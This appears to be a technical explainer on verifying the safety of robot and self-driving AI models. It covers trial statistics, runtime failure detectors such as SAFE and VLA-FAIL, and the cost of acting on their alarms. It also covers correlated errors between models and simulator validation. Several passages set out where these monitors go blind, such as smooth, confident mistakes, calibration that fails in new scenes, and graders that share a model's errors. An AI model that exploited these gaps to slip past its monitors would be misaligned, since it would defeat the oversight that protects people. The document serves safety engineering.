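With no failures in 20 runs, the trial rules out only failure rates above about 14%, or one cup in seven, with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 22%. Both figures apply only to the conditions of the trial. If all 20 runs used the same ceramic cup and camera position, they provide almost no evidence about how the robot would perform with a steel cup or a camera knocked out of position.

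Detecting a small difference between two versions of a robot takes many runs. Gupta tested a two-armed robot in simulation with and without a filter that limits its movements. The robot succeeded in 31 of 50 runs without the filter (62%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 74%) and in 28 of 50 with it (56%). Gupta correctly reports no significant loss of performance, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of 13. Detecting a real drop from 62% to 56% four times out of five would take roughly 1,050 runs of each version.

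Trials that look for unsafe behaviour on real arms are smaller still. Fan and colleagues filmed a low-cost arm, checked it against two kinds of safety rule and found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs. That is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 34%. Unsafe successes therefore happen outside simulation, but this trial can't establish whether they are more or less common than in simulation. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), one group that let a leading general-purpose model steer a robot's gripper directly had to stop its real-world tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

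## Detecting failures while the system runs

Twenty faultless runs can't rule out that a robot fails one time in ten, so developers also try to catch failures as they happen. A failure detector estimates during operation whether the model is failing or about to fail. Suppose a robot closes its gripper beside a cup of soup and moves on to the microwave without the cup. A checker that tests proposed movements against speed and force limits may approve every movement, but a failure detector should raise an alarm. The robot then needs a fallback, such as repeating the grasp or calling a person, and a poor fallback can make a correct alarm useless.

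The table sorts detectors by the information they use.

| Information used | Sign of trouble | A failure it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The VLA's internal values | They resemble the values from earlier failed runs | A new kind of failure |
| Several movements sampled at the same moment | The samples disagree | A mistake that every sample repeats |
| Images or internal values, compared with training data | The situation is unfamiliar | A mistake in a familiar scene |
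| Commands sent to the arm | Jerks, reversals or constant changes of plan | A smooth movement towards the wrong object |
| An estimate of progress | The task is behind schedule | Prompt completion of the wrong task |
| Video, watched by a second VLM | The VLM judges that the task is going badly | An error too small or too quick to see |

### How SAFE scores a run

A widely copied detector of the first kind is SAFE. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, noticed that a VLA's internal values often drift into the same region when it is failing, whatever the task. SAFE learns to recognise that region in four steps:

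1. Engineers run the VLA many times on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. At each moment t, the software takes the values from the VLA's last layer, just before they become movements, and combines them into one list of numbers, e_t.
3. A small network g turns each list into a number, and a standard function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

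s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

4. The detector raises an alarm if the score rises above a threshold.

Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. The network has only two layers and adds less than a millisecond to each step. A second version replaces the running total with a network that has memory.

Gu and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Across four simulated tests, the SAFE detector averaged 78% on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 74% for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no detector exceeded 64% on new tasks, perhaps because the real failures were more varied.

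*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) addresses a weakness in SAFE's training labels. If a robot drops a cup 20 seconds into a run, SAFE also treats the first 20 seconds as failure, although the robot was doing well. Its alarms can therefore come too early or too late. Marking the moment of failure in every recording would fix this but take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues instead train the detector first on signs of trouble that can be identified automatically, such as frozen or erratic movements. People then mark the moment of failure only in the recordings the detector is least certain about. Ma and colleagues report better detection with three VLAs.

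### Setting the threshold

SAFE's threshold changes over the course of a run:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h_t is a margin above it. Engineers choose the margin using conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a limit with a known error rate.

The simplest version uses the same margin h throughout. Suppose engineers already have the average curve and collect 99 more successful runs. For each one, they record the furthest that its score ever rose above the curve. They sort these 99 amounts and use the 95th smallest as h. If the next successful run is like the other 99, its own largest rise is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 5 in 100 chance of landing above the 95th amount and causing a false alarm. SAFE lets the margin vary with time, but the reasoning is the same. For a chosen false-alarm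 rate α,

P(s_t stays below μ_t + h_t throughout a successful run) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee limits only false alarms, so it would hold even if the network produced random scores or SAFE missed every failure.

The lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee also depends on the number of successful calibration runs. With n successful runs, that rate is 1/(n + 1), so a team with 14 can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 15, or about 7%.

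The most important condition is that the next run is "like the other 99". Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new run in among the old ones would make no detectable difference. A robot that calibrates in a tidy kitchen and then works in a cluttered one breaks this condition. It may hesitate more in the clutter, even in runs that succeed, which raises its scores and causes more false alarms. A new task can have the same effect. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, false alarms stayed close to the chosen rate in two of five tests and exceeded it in the other three.

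### Calibrating for changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this problem by adding distracting objects, changing the background or rewording the instruction, then running the VLA again. They use both the new and original runs to train SAFE's network and set its threshold.

The test conditions differed from the original ones in lighting, clutter, objects and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The last two columns show averages over false-alarm settings from 10% to 90%.

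| Model and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, most of all with π0 on a real arm. But a detector that raised an alarm on every run there would have had a higher F1 score than SAFECAST, because more than half of the runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly trigger no alarm. The averages also include results at false-alarm rates that no household would accept, such as 90%, so they don't show how well SAFECAST would work at a usable rate.

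Adding changed scenes doesn't restore the guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the mixture is right, the guarantee applies only to the mixture as a whole. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate over equal numbers of tidy and cluttered kitchens might have a rate of 2% in the tidy ones and 18% in the cluttered ones. The calibration also doesn't cover changes that nobody thought of, such as a new gripper.

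Developers can do much of this work in simulation. A network trained on simulated runs, with a threshold set on real runs under changed conditions, did better than one that used only the smaller set of real runs.

### Different models fail in different ways

Collecting failed runs is slow and can damage the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead detects failures by combining two signals that need no examples of failure.

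VLA-FAIL can raise an alarm from either of two signals. The first measures how far the VLA's internal values are from those it produced on its training data, allowing for how much each value normally varies. The second compares successive plans. A VLA may plan 50 positions, execute 25 and then plan again, which gives it two plans for the same 25 moments. In a good run, the two nearly agree. VLA-FAIL averages the difference between them and divides it by the arm's speed, because a disagreement of two centimetres matters more when the arm is slowly stacking blocks than when it is quickly crossing the table. It also smooths the result over time, since an occasional change of plan is normal.

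The signals catch different failures. Comparing plans works well when the arm becomes jerky, while unfamiliar internal values are better at revealing a robot that repeats the same failed grasp. Combining them doesn't always improve accuracy, because the combination produces the false alarms of both. Seligmann and colleagues scored the detectors on six real tasks, with 1 as a perfect score. On their kitchen task with π0.5, comparing plans scored 0.99, unfamiliarity 0.62 and the combination 0.74. On a task with cups, the combination did slightly better than either signal alone, scoring 0.63 against 0.60 and 0.58. A developer who doesn't know how a robot will fail may still prefer the combination, which adds only 1 to 2% to the computing time.

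Neither signal detects a confident, consistent mistake. If the robot smoothly fetches the sugar bowl instead of the cup, its plans agree and its internal values may look familiar.

A model's design also affects which signs of failure are useful. Gupta compared three small robot models in simulation. VQ-BeT builds its movements from a fixed set of learned pieces, ACT outputs chunks of continuous movement, and Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into movements. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent for three signs.

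| Sign of failure | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals of direction | 93 | 91 | 79 |
| Jerky movement | 88 | 69 | 41 |
| Breaking the speed limit | 69 | 52 | 41 |

Reversals in direction were a useful warning of failure for all three models, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction isn't making progress. Jerky motion was a useful warning mainly for VQ-BeT, which jumps from one learned piece of motion to the next. Diffusion Policy tended to fail by stalling smoothly. Its successful runs broke the speed limit slightly more often than its failed ones, because confident movements are faster.

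These results come from 50 to 100 runs per model, and ACT had a different task from the other two, so the task may explain part of the difference. Gupta didn't test OpenVLA or π0. A speed limit is still worth having because it reduces the force of a collision. But a developer should test whether speed violations indicate that the task is failing on a given model before treating them as a sign of failure.

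### Measuring progress and using a second model

A robot that misses the cup usually falls behind schedule. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, turn this into a detector that learns only from successful runs. In a successful run of length T, the fraction of the task remaining at time t is 1 − t/T. They fit a simple weighted sum of π0.5's internal values to predict this fraction. In a new run, the failure score is

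s_t = (predicted fraction remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If the soup normally takes 20 seconds, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the prediction is still 80% because the gripper is empty, the score is 0.3.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this detector with the main alternatives on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. SAFE's simpler version had a ROC-AUC of 93% and the progress detector 91%. Two other detectors respond to unfamiliar images, which a new task produces even when the robot is doing it well. They reached 87% and 88%, but fell to 66% and 67% on tasks absent from their training, compared with 90% for both SAFE and the progress detector.

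In the same study, Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video, scored 78% as supplied and 92% after extra training on successes and failures from the same tasks. A second VLM can in principle catch the sugar-bowl mistake, because it can compare the object with the instruction. But each check took 550 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with less than a tenth of a millisecond for the progress detector.

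None of these detectors gave much early warning. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed five of them, with false alarms held at 5%. The best had caught 37% of failures by halfway through the run, and the best had caught 77% by the end. An alarm in the last few seconds may come after the failure has already happened.

The results on a real arm are harder to interpret because each task had only 20 runs. On pouring coffee beans, the progress detector scored 26%, much worse than guessing, after training on all six tasks, and 84% after training without this one. Removing the relevant examples shouldn't improve a detector, so 20 runs are probably too few to judge it on a single task.

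### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can avoid some failures by asking a question before it moves. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method for this. KnowNo uses the older arrangement, in which a language model picks the robot's skills.

KnowNo has the language model write several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question and give each option a probability. The robot keeps every option above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when the table holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. With a cut-off of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.4 for the metal one, the robot asks which to use. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without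 asking.

Engineers set the cut-off using conformal prediction. They collect instructions with known correct answers and choose a value that the correct answer scores above in, say, 90% of cases. If later instructions are similar, the correct answer will be among the options kept about 90% of the time.

KnowNo's guarantee limits a different error from SAFE's. It controls how often the robot discards the correct option, but not how often it asks a person for help. A robot that asked about everything would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so it doesn't apply when the robot chooses the correct bowl and then drops it.

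Later work has tried to make systems more selective about when they ask questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the language model earlier examples with explanations to help it tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. *Explore until Confident* (2024), by Ren, Clark and colleagues, applied the idea to a robot that explores a building to answer a question and has to decide when it has seen enough.

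### Whether acting on an alarm helps

As a robot fails less often, a larger share of its failure detector's alarms are false. A detector might catch 77% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of successful runs. If the robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, that detector catches about eight of the failures and interrupts about 50 runs that would have succeeded, so about six out of seven alarms are false.

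Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, therefore judge a detector by what happens when the robot acts on its alarms. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 in simulation and saved the complete state of the robot, the scene and the model every 8 or 10 steps. From any saved state, they could let the model continue or run a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and backs away before the model resumes. They simulated 128,340 of these continuations, or branches.

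In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them contained a moment from which continuing would have succeeded at least half the time. With the recovery routine as a second option, the number rose to 34. The routine wasn't always better than continuing. For π0.5, each option could save 25 of 55 failures. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had deliberately disturbed, the routine could save 41 of 87 failures, while continuing could save 51. An alarm can therefore help or harm depending on which fallback it triggers.

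Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also examined the simplest fallback, in which the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the task starts again. An alarm during a run that would fail saves the robot's remaining time on that run, but a false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded and adds a reset. They measured all losses in resets and weighted time so that a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset.

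### The break-even false-alarm rate

The highest false-alarm rate worth accepting follows from comparing those two effects. Let p be the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures the detector catches. Let c be the cost of one step. A failed run would last T_f steps, and the alarm comes after t_d steps, so each detected failure saves c(T_f − t_d). The reset and the next attempt would have been necessary anyway. Per run, the average saving is

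p × d × c × (T_f − t_d)

Now let f be the false-alarm rate. Each false alarm costs one reset and another attempt. The expected cost of that attempt, including any retries it needs, is C. The alarm also saves the remaining steps of the interrupted run, which would have lasted T_s steps but stopped after t_fa. The average loss per run is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even rate:

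f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T_f − t_d) ÷ [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

One of the detectors in *RESCUE* raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.72% of runs failed, and the detector caught 87.9% of the failures. Failed runs lasted 220 steps and the alarms came at step 133 on average, so each detected failure saved 87 steps. A step cost 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets, because a typical successful run took 97 steps. False alarms came at about step 62 of runs that would have lasted 116, and the expected cost C was 0.297. The calculation is then

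- saving per detected failure: 0.00103 × 87 ≈ 0.090 resets
- loss per false alarm: 1 + 0.297 − 0.00103 × 54 ≈ 1.24 resets
- break-even rate: 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The loss from a false alarm is about 14 times the saving from a correct one. The detector's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so it added 0.084 resets per completed task. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would cause a net loss if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the model and on when the false alarms came.

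In the two main tests, no real detector was clearly better than never intervening. A detector modelled on SAFE also had the calibration problem, as a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5% on new data. Replacing the reset with the recovery routine cut the added costs to between a third and a thirteenth of what they had been, but there was still no clear benefit. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of detector and fallback raised no alarms on the test runs.

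Detectors are more likely to help when failures are common. On the deliberately weakened models, the SAFE-style detector lowered costs in three of six tests, with the largest gain where 34% of runs failed. Ordinary accuracy scores would not have predicted this pattern. Across 15 combinations of detector and test set, the usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost measure never favoured using a detector over leaving the robot alone.

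The test conditions partly explain this. Every failure was a run that reached its time limit without the robot doing any damage, so an early alarm could save only time. But the arm-movement detector was still a net loss when the time for a typical run was counted as half a reset instead of a tenth.

### Adding the cost of an injury

The *RESCUE* formula leaves out the harm that real failures can do to people. Let H be the average harm from injuries per failure that nobody stops, again measured in resets. If one such failure in 10,000 causes an injury, and the injury is as bad as 10,000 resets, H is 1. Let v be the share of detected failures in which the alarm comes early enough to prevent injury.

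Each detected failure now saves an additional vH. A false alarm also becomes more costly, because it leads to another attempt, which may itself fail and injure someone. There are p/(1 − p) failures for every completed task, so C rises by that number times H. The new break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × [c(T_f − t_d) + vH/d′] ÷ [1 + C + H × p/(1 − p) − c(T_s − t_fa)], with d′ = 1

where d′ is the cost of one reset. Because the unit of cost is a reset, d′ drops out, and the saving per detected failure is simply c(T_f − t_d) + vH. The table applies this to the same detector.

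| Injury cost per unstopped failure (H) | Every alarm in time (v = 1) | Half in time (v = 0.5) | None in time (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the detector is worth using once H exceeds about 0.6, if every alarm comes in time. If an injury is as bad as 10,000 resets, H reaches 0.6 when about one in 16,600 unstopped failures causes an injury. If only half of the alarms come in time, H has to exceed 1.3, which corresponds to an injury in about one in 7,500 unstopped failures. The conclusion that robots should ignore these detectors therefore holds only where failures are nearly harmless, as they were in the simulation.

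The last column shows that an alarm is not always better than none when people are at risk. If the alarms always come too late, giving injuries more weight makes the detector less attractive, because each false alarm exposes people to another attempt.

The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless and that injuries happen only in failed runs, but neither is always true. An arm that freezes while holding hot soup over a child is still dangerous, and a recovery routine that opens the gripper could be worse. A run that puts the steel cup in the microwave and starts it may count as a success in the training data, in which case a detector like SAFE would learn not to flag such runs.

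### Choosing a fallback for a car

Researchers developed and tested all of these detectors on robot arms, which can often stop where they are. A moving car has less time and fewer safe options. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second is heading for a lane closure 100 metres ahead, and its VLM has missed the sign. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, which leaves 2.5 seconds for the detector to catch the error and the software to start braking. A detector that usually notices a failure halfway through a run would be of little use here.

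SAFE's guarantee is also hard to apply to driving, because it covers a whole run, and a drive has no natural equivalent of a one-minute household task. If engineers treated each minute of driving as a run and accepted a 1% false-alarm rate, a car would average 0.6 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would average 6,000 a day. If each false alarm made a car stop in its lane, the detector would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

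A stationary car on a fast road is a serious hazard. A lorry driver at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 119 metres to stop. In October 2025, two crashes in the United States each killed the driver of a stopped Tesla Model 3. At night on 6 October, one of the cars was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. One truck changed lanes to avoid it, but another hit it from behind, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4*. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit the other car on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

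The crashes drew attention in 2026, when the news site Electrek matched them to reports that Tesla had filed with the US regulator. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, the reports list a driver-assistance system as verified engaged and the car's speed as zero. They don't establish why either car stopped. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version, and Florida troopers couldn't explain the stop. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* explains that carmakers have to report a crash if driver assistance was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A report therefore doesn't show that the system caused the stop. Nothing public connects either crash to a VLM or to a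 failure detector. The crashes are evidence that standing still in a live lane is dangerous, whatever the reason for stopping.

Engineers can choose a fallback by comparing its risk with the risk of carrying on. The risk of carrying on is the chance that the model really is failing when the alarm sounds, multiplied by the chance of a crash if it is failing and the car continues. If those chances are 10% and 1 in 100, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Suppose that stopping in the lane has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash and pulling onto the hard shoulder has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The car should then pull over if it can, and otherwise keep driving. If the chance that the model is failing were 50%, the risk of carrying on would be 1 in 200, and even stopping in the lane would be safer than carrying on. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones separately for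 motorways, city streets and tunnels.

The comparison supports matching the response to the strength of the alarm. After a weak alarm, the car can slow slightly and leave a larger gap, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. If the VLM only makes suggestions, the car can also ignore those to speed up or change lanes while the fast system keeps driving. A stronger alarm can justify pulling over, or switching to a separate planner provided that planner can handle the scene.

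How the system hands over to a person depends on who is available. In a car with driver assistance, the driver should already be watching but may still need several seconds to understand the problem. A robotaxi can have a remote worker check whether an officer is waving it through, if it can wait safely for the answer. Waiting is dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, so the car may need to reach a safe place before it requests the check.

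## How much evidence a deployment would need

A detector that misses one failure in five may be good enough if the model rarely fails and a missed failure rarely hurts anyone. To find out whether it is, a developer needs a safety target for the whole car, an estimate of the risk that the model adds, and enough data to trust that estimate.

### The target and the rule of three

Safety targets for self-driving cars usually start from human driving, which leads to about one death every 1 million to 10 million hours, depending on the region. Developers often require a rate ten times lower, because the human figures include drunk drivers and other uncertainties. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, cite a target of at most one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. They say the right target is open to debate and that theirs is meant to show the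 scale of the problem.

The calculation that gave a limit of 14% for 20 faultless robot runs also works for hours of driving. If p is the chance of a failure in each of n independent hours, the 95% limit on p after a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 10⁷ hours therefore takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years. For a target of one failure in 10⁸ hours, they would need 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n.

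This argument became a standard objection to road testing in 2016, when *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied it to the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Even in the best case, with no deaths, cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour.

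Accepting less confidence shortens the test. Carmakers sometimes use 50% for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million, but a car exactly at the limit would then pass half the time. Developers can also count evidence from before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road miles with earlier evidence and makes pessimistic assumptions about whatever that evidence leaves open. In one comparison, this method requires 69 million miles where RAND's requires 275 million, though stronger claims still require impractically many miles. The reduction depends on how good the earlier evidence is, and a developer has little of it for a VLM it has just licensed or updated.

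### A worked example

Developers can also estimate the risk from its parts. Suppose a car has a VLM, a failure detector and a checker, and sometimes meets a critical scene, such as an officer overriding a green light. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets a critical scene | Once in 100 hours | 10⁻² |
| The VLM misreads it | 2% of scenes | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
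| The detector misses the error | 20% of misreadings | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The checker passes the resulting path | Half of those | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Someone suffers severe harm | 1% of those | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The result is one case of severe harm in 5 million hours. If we count each case as a death, this is twice the rate that the easier target allows, even before we include crashes with other causes.

The 20% has to hold for the VLM's errors in these scenes. If the detector always fails when the VLM does, the third step removes no cases, and the rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one case in a million hours.

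### How often two models fail together

Good measurements of shared errors exist for language models that grade text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with an average of 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

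For two components with error rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation of ρ,

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Suppose a car uses two VLMs to read gestures, and each is wrong in 2% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one scene in 2,500. If their errors have a correlation of 0.07, both are wrong in about one scene in 560. At a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about one in 90, and the second VLM is wrong in 57% of the scenes that the first gets wrong.

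These models were judging text, so the correlations may be quite different for reading gestures. Adding weak models is also not an easy way to gain independence. In the same tests, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote of eleven leading and small models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. The fact that a second VLM comes from another company is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the first one's mistakes.

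A good VLM also makes few errors on which to measure the detector and the checker. In 3,000 critical scenes, a 2% misread rate produces 60 errors. If the detector misses 12 of them, its miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. If the checker then passes six of those 12, its miss rate is 50%, with an interval of 25% to 75%. The uncertainty in both rates carries over to the final risk estimate.

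### A tighter limit on misreadings

If the VLM misread only 0.1% of critical scenes, the example would depend much less on its safeguards. Even if the detector and checker caught nothing, the rate of severe harm would be

10⁻² × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

By the rule of three, showing that the model misreads at most 0.1% of critical scenes takes about 3,000 representative critical scenes with no misreading. Encountering that many in ordinary driving would take 300,000 hours, which a hundred cars could complete in four months. Those hours are only 1% of the driving needed to prove the whole target directly.

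The VLM's error rate would have to be far below the 0.1% limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A VLM that misread exactly 0.1% of scenes would get through 3,000 without an error only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it could misread no more than about one scene in 28,000. If testers allowed one error, they would need about 4,700 scenes. Published hallucination rates for driving models are mostly far above 0.1%, although they cover different tasks.

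The limit on misreadings doesn't establish how often critical scenes occur or how often an uncaught error hurts someone. Fleet recordings can show how often the scenes occur. The injury rate usually has to come from simulation, because measuring it on the road would mean letting cars make dangerous errors, such as driving into cross traffic.

### Seeking out the scenes

Testers can shorten the 300,000 hours by searching existing recordings for critical scenes or by staging them on a track. Topan and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance feature that is allowed to cause at most one serious traffic conflict at intersections in 20,000 hours. Proving this takes about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict, but testers only have to simulate the intersections, which can cut the computation by orders of magnitude. They still need 60,000 hours of recordings that match where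 customers drive. If most of the recordings come from motorways, they can't support a claim about intersections.

A collection of hard scenes rarely has the same mix as the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, correct for this by weighting each kind of scene. If wᵢ is the share of scenes of kind i in real driving and θᵢ is the failure rate in those scenes, the overall rate is

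θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

If 90% of critical scenes involve temporary signs and 10% involve officers directing traffic, and the VLM misreads 1% of the sign scenes and 11% of the officer scenes, its overall error rate is 2%. A test with equal numbers of both would give 6%. Weighting each result by how common that kind of scene is on the road would correct this to 2%, but it can't correct a test with no officers, which would give 1%, because there is no officer result to weight. The weights also go out of date as roadworks and new roads change how often cars encounter each kind of scene.

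Testing every kind of scene on a list doesn't reveal how much risk remains, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car safer. Testers might fix a dozen faults that would each have appeared once in 5,000 years and overlook one that appears every five years. Whether targeted tests find faults faster than ordinary driving depends on how common the faulty scenes are. Suppose testers divide their runs equally among ten kinds of scene. Over the same number of runs, ordinary driving would test a kind that makes up half of real driving five times as often, but a kind that makes up 1% only a tenth as often. Officers and burning vehicles are rare, so targeted tests suit VLMs well, provided somebody has thought of the scene.

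### What a simulator has to prove first

Simulation gives testers more scenes and lets them see what happens after a mistake, but a simulator can be wrong too. NVIDIA checks its simulators by rerunning a recorded drive with the same vehicle build, software and sensor inputs. Any difference between the simulated and real results measures the simulator's error. This check covers only what the car did during the recorded drive. If a new VLM makes the car take a different path around the officer, testers have no recording of that path to compare with the simulation.

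Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated failure rate and a real one into three parts: chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the real runs, and the simulator's own bias. More runs reduce the chance variation but not the bias. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenes (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, and they meet the target only after improving the simulator.

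Checking a simulator against 500 real scenes can be too easy to pass for severe failures. Those scenes will probably contain none, so a simulator that never produces a severe failure will match them perfectly on this measure.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how simulation can make a small real test more precise without assuming that the simulator is right. They run some scenes both on the road and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The pairs reveal how simulated results relate to real ones, and the method uses that relationship to adjust the real average. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between simulated and real results, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its original value:

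1 − [k ÷ (k + n)] × ρ²

Luo and colleagues measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulated runs. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995. Using the simulated runs cut the variance of the estimated average by 83%, so the 138 real drives gave as precise an average as 807 would have alone.

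The same method gave almost no benefit for a four-legged robot. The correlation between its simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by less than 1%. Training a network to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. By the formula, 145 pairs would then give an estimate as precise as 200 real runs. But training the network took another 50 pairs, so the method needed only about five fewer real runs overall.

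Sim2Val estimates averages, but a safety target concerns rare events. A car can keep a safe average distance from other vehicles and still hit one. If the VLM doesn't misread an officer in any of the 138 pairs, the pairs can't show whether it misreads the same officers in simulation as on the road. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet cover such extremes and that it assumes the test scenes represent the conditions in use.

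### Generated scenes and shared graders

Developers can create scenes that nobody has recorded by altering a real recording or generating a scene from scratch. NVIDIA mainly alters recordings, for instance by changing when a crossing car arrives or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates matching camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

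Waymo's announcement includes examples but no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match reality. Such scenes are good for finding failures that engineers can investigate, such as the car driving towards a generated fire. They are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because a generator may draw officers in the clear, textbook poses that are easiest for a VLM to interpret. Estimating that rate would also require measuring how often such scenes occur in real driving.

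The results also need grading. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, so its Critic, which shares a foundation model with the Driver, does much of the grading. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The grader therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer.

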